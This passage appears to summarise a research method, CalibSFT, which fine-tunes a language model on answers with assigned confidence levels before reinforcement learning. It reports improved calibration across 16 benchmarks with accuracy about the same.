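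Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a fine-tuning step before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 answers from the model and calculate the share that are right. They set the confidence of each right answer halfway between that share and 100%, and of each wrong answer halfway between that share and 0%. If 40% of the answers are right, the right ones get a confidence of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers at each confidence level, because 61% of the assigned confidences would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%, and very easy and impossible questions would dominate. They use only the right answers to teach reasoning. On 16 benchmarks, including general reasoning tasks unlike the mathematics used in training, CalibSFT improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried and kept accuracy about the same.
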